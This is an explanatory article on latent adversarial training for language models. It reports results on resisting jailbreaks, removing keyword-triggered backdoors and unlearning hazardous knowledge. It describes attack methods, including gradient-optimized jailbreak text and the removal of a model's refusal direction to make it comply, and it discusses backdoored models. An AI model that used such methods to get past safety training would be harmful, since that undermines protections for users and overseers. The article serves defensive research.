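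Sinha and colleagues had used the name "latent adversarial training" three years earlier, but Jermyn's post doesn't cite them or any other vision work. When a reader asked about experiments, the only papers anyone linked were the two language-model studies from 2024. In the earlier study, Casper and colleagues connected the vision and safety research, citing Sankaranarayanan, Sinha, Park and Lee, and Qian for the method and thanking Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts.

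### How the method works in a language model

A modern language model is a stack of transformer layers. For each token, a word or part of a word, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds two updates to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other comes from a feedforward network. A perturbation added to the residual stream therefore remains part of the sum that every later layer takes as input.

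In untargeted LAT, the attack makes the desired answer less likely, whatever replaces it. In targeted LAT, it makes a particular undesired answer more likely, such as compliance with a harmful request. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a general version of the targeted method, using triples of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. One round of training has four parts:

1. Run the request through the model up to several layers, usually four spaced evenly through the network.
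2. Use PGD to find perturbations at those layers that make the harmful answer more likely. Each layer has its own ℓ2 budget, and only the tokens of the request are perturbed, not those of the answer.
3. With the perturbations in place, update the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Without perturbations, train on ordinary conversations or penalize changes to the model's predictions on them, so that it remains useful.

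Adding untargeted attacks instead gave similar protection against some attacks and much worse protection against others.

### Refusal and its cost

Sheshadri and colleagues tested refusal with six kinds of attack, ranging from plain harmful requests to text that a program had optimized to get past the model's training. The results for Llama-3-8B-instruct were:

| Training | Average attack success | Most successful attack | MMLU | Training passes |
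|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | None |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 1× |
| Refusal training with embedding and hidden-layer perturbations | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 9× |

The perturbations cut the average success rate by more than two-thirds and lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 2.6 points. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But the perturbations in the last row apply to both the embeddings and the hidden layers, so these figures can't show how much the hidden layers contributed.

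Sheshadri and colleagues also tried perturbing only the embeddings of Llama-2-7B-chat. Perturbing the hidden layers as well gave the best average robustness, and the model answered 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 94.4% for embedding perturbations alone and 97.6% for the original model.

They also compared LAT with R2D2, which trains on attacks made of real tokens. Finding those attacks requires testing many token replacements, so R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as refusal training, while LAT needed 9 times as many. The gap was smaller in GPU hours, which account for passes that run in parallel, but R2D2 still took about 36 times as many as LAT. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives this saving as the reason for attacking hidden states. However, perturbing only the embeddings also took 9 times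 as many passes as refusal training, so the saving comes from using continuous perturbations rather than from applying them deeper in the network.

### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

To study backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used five existing language models, each with a secret keyword that made it give harmful answers. They fine-tuned the models without the keywords, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A separate model then scored the models' answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

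On one model, the average score with the keyword present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. In another test, which used approximate keywords reconstructed by a red team for training, the average score over the five models was −5.0 after DPO and 2.6 after DPO with LAT. LAT lowered MMLU by less than one percentage point relative to DPO alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoor removal as very successful in all cases, but after training without any keyword information, one model still scored 3.9 on ordinary prompts and 0.0 with its keyword. Part of this gap could come from the odd keyword itself, which might lower the quality of any model's answers. Testing the same keyword on a model that never had the backdoor would measure this effect.

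They also used LAT to help models forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Adding it to one unlearning method lowered accuracy on biology questions from 37.4% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But a small amount of retraining brought much of the knowledge back, closing on average 74.7% of the gap to the original model after unlearning without LAT and 59.9% after unlearning with it, so in many cases the training had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it.

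### Weaknesses that survive training

Sheshadri and colleagues could still find prompts by hand that got past their Llama-3 model. They also found the method hard to configure, with results that depended on the dataset, the layers and the perturbation size. They tested no model with more than 10 billion parameters.

Changes inside the model can also remain effective. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream and that removing it makes a model comply. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* examines how untargeted LAT at layer 4 affects that direction in Llama-2-7B-chat. It compares activations for harmful and harmless requests and measures how much of the difference lies along its main directions.

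| Training | Share along the top two directions | Refusals after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 54% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbations | 49% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 74% | 16.9% |

LAT made refusal more concentrated, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over many directions. The LAT model refused slightly less often than the original after this change, though their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Embedding training did clearly better than both. A direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective at weakening the other two models.

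The result matters most for models with public weights, since removing a direction requires access to the activations. Casper and colleagues did not claim to protect against attackers with that access, and the experiment doesn't cover targeted LAT. Still, a model trained against hidden-layer perturbations was no more robust to a simple one. PGD with a small budget limits the size of the perturbation, while removing a direction subtracts the activations' entire component along it, however large.

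### What language-model researchers kept and changed

| Item | Vision | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the perturbation | Mostly PGD or a single gradient step | PGD |
| Layer | Chosen by trying several | Chosen by trying several, later often four spread through the network |
| Budget | Usually ℓ∞, sometimes tied to pixel attacks | Usually ℓ2, chosen by trial |
| Random-noise control | In some studies | In Casper and colleagues' study, but often missing later |
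| Objective | Classify correctly | Make a chosen harmful answer unlikely and preserve general ability |
| Attacker | Changes pixels by at most ε | Can write any text |
| Test | Accuracy on clean and attacked images | Attack success, ability tests and harmless requests |

The inner loop of adversarial training has barely changed. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses LAT as a baseline with 16 PGD steps, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 8. Both train only small add-on matrices called adapters, so fine-tuning takes little compute.

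Researchers are starting to replace the layer sweep with a rule of thumb. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and settled on layer 4 of 32 for text generation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* places its perturbations at roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the depth in three different models. Reusing the same depths is convenient, but the best depth in the vision experiments varied with the network and the goal.

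Perturbation budgets are still hard to interpret. The two 2026 papers use ℓ2 limits of 6.0 and 2.0. A limit of 6.0 lets the attack change one number by 6 or 3,600 numbers by 0.1 each, which is the kind of shared budget that Jermyn's commenter wanted. But *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* applies its limit of 2.0 to all three models, and a perturbation of that length could be large for one model and small for another.

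Models may also once again be able to weaken the perturbation by scaling up their activations. Many language models normalize the residual stream just before each layer, which is too late to prevent this because the perturbation has already been added. Suppose a token's residual vector has length 20 and the perturbation has length 2. If training makes the vector ten times longer, normalization cancels the growth and the next layer receives the same clean input, but the perturbation has shrunk from 10% of the vector to 1%. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalizing before they added the perturbation. Short fine-tuning with adapters may be too limited for the scaling to occur, which could be checked by measuring the length of the residual stream before and after LAT.

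Sinha's and Casper's groups used random noise as a control, but the main comparisons in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues leave it out. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) instead uses random noise for training. It adds normalized noise to vulnerable layers for 20 training steps, then blends the new weights with the original ones to protect general ability, which it checks with math problems and commonsense questions. Running this method and PGD with the same layers and budget would show whether searching for worst-case perturbations justifies the extra computation in language models.

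The attack's objective has changed most. A vision attack only has to make the label wrong, while targeted LAT needs an example of the behavior to prevent. This loses some of LAT's original appeal for safety, which was the prospect of fixing failures nobody had described. The example can be quite indirect, however. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains on statements from a personality questionnaire. Its attack pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements, and training teaches the model to keep giving the desirable response.

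For images, Sinha and colleagues derived a limit on hidden-layer perturbations from the inputs an attacker was permitted to use. Researchers can't do this for text, because attackers can rewrite the whole prompt and so have no fixed limit on their changes.

Language-model researchers did not adopt the pixel benchmarks, such as CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack and RobustBench, because they make no sense for text. But AutoAttack's way of combining several attacks into one score would still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues report each attack separately. If all six attacks used the same requests, at least one attack succeeded on between 6.8% and 11.0% of requests for the Llama-3 model with LAT, well above the 1.8% average across attacks. They used another language model to judge which answers were harmful, and they estimate that in some cases most of the answers it marked as successful attacks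 were false alarms, so the true rates could be lower.

On the original Llama-3 model, an attack that uses gradients succeeded 19.7% of the time, compared with 8.9% for an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. After LAT the order reversed, with success rates of 0.9% and 3.3%. Athalye and colleagues list a similar reversal among the symptoms of gradient masking. The reversal had already appeared after plain refusal training, with rates of 3.9% and 14.3%, so LAT did not cause it. The two attacks also produce very different text, and the model may have learned to refuse the strange strings that gradient searches tend to find.
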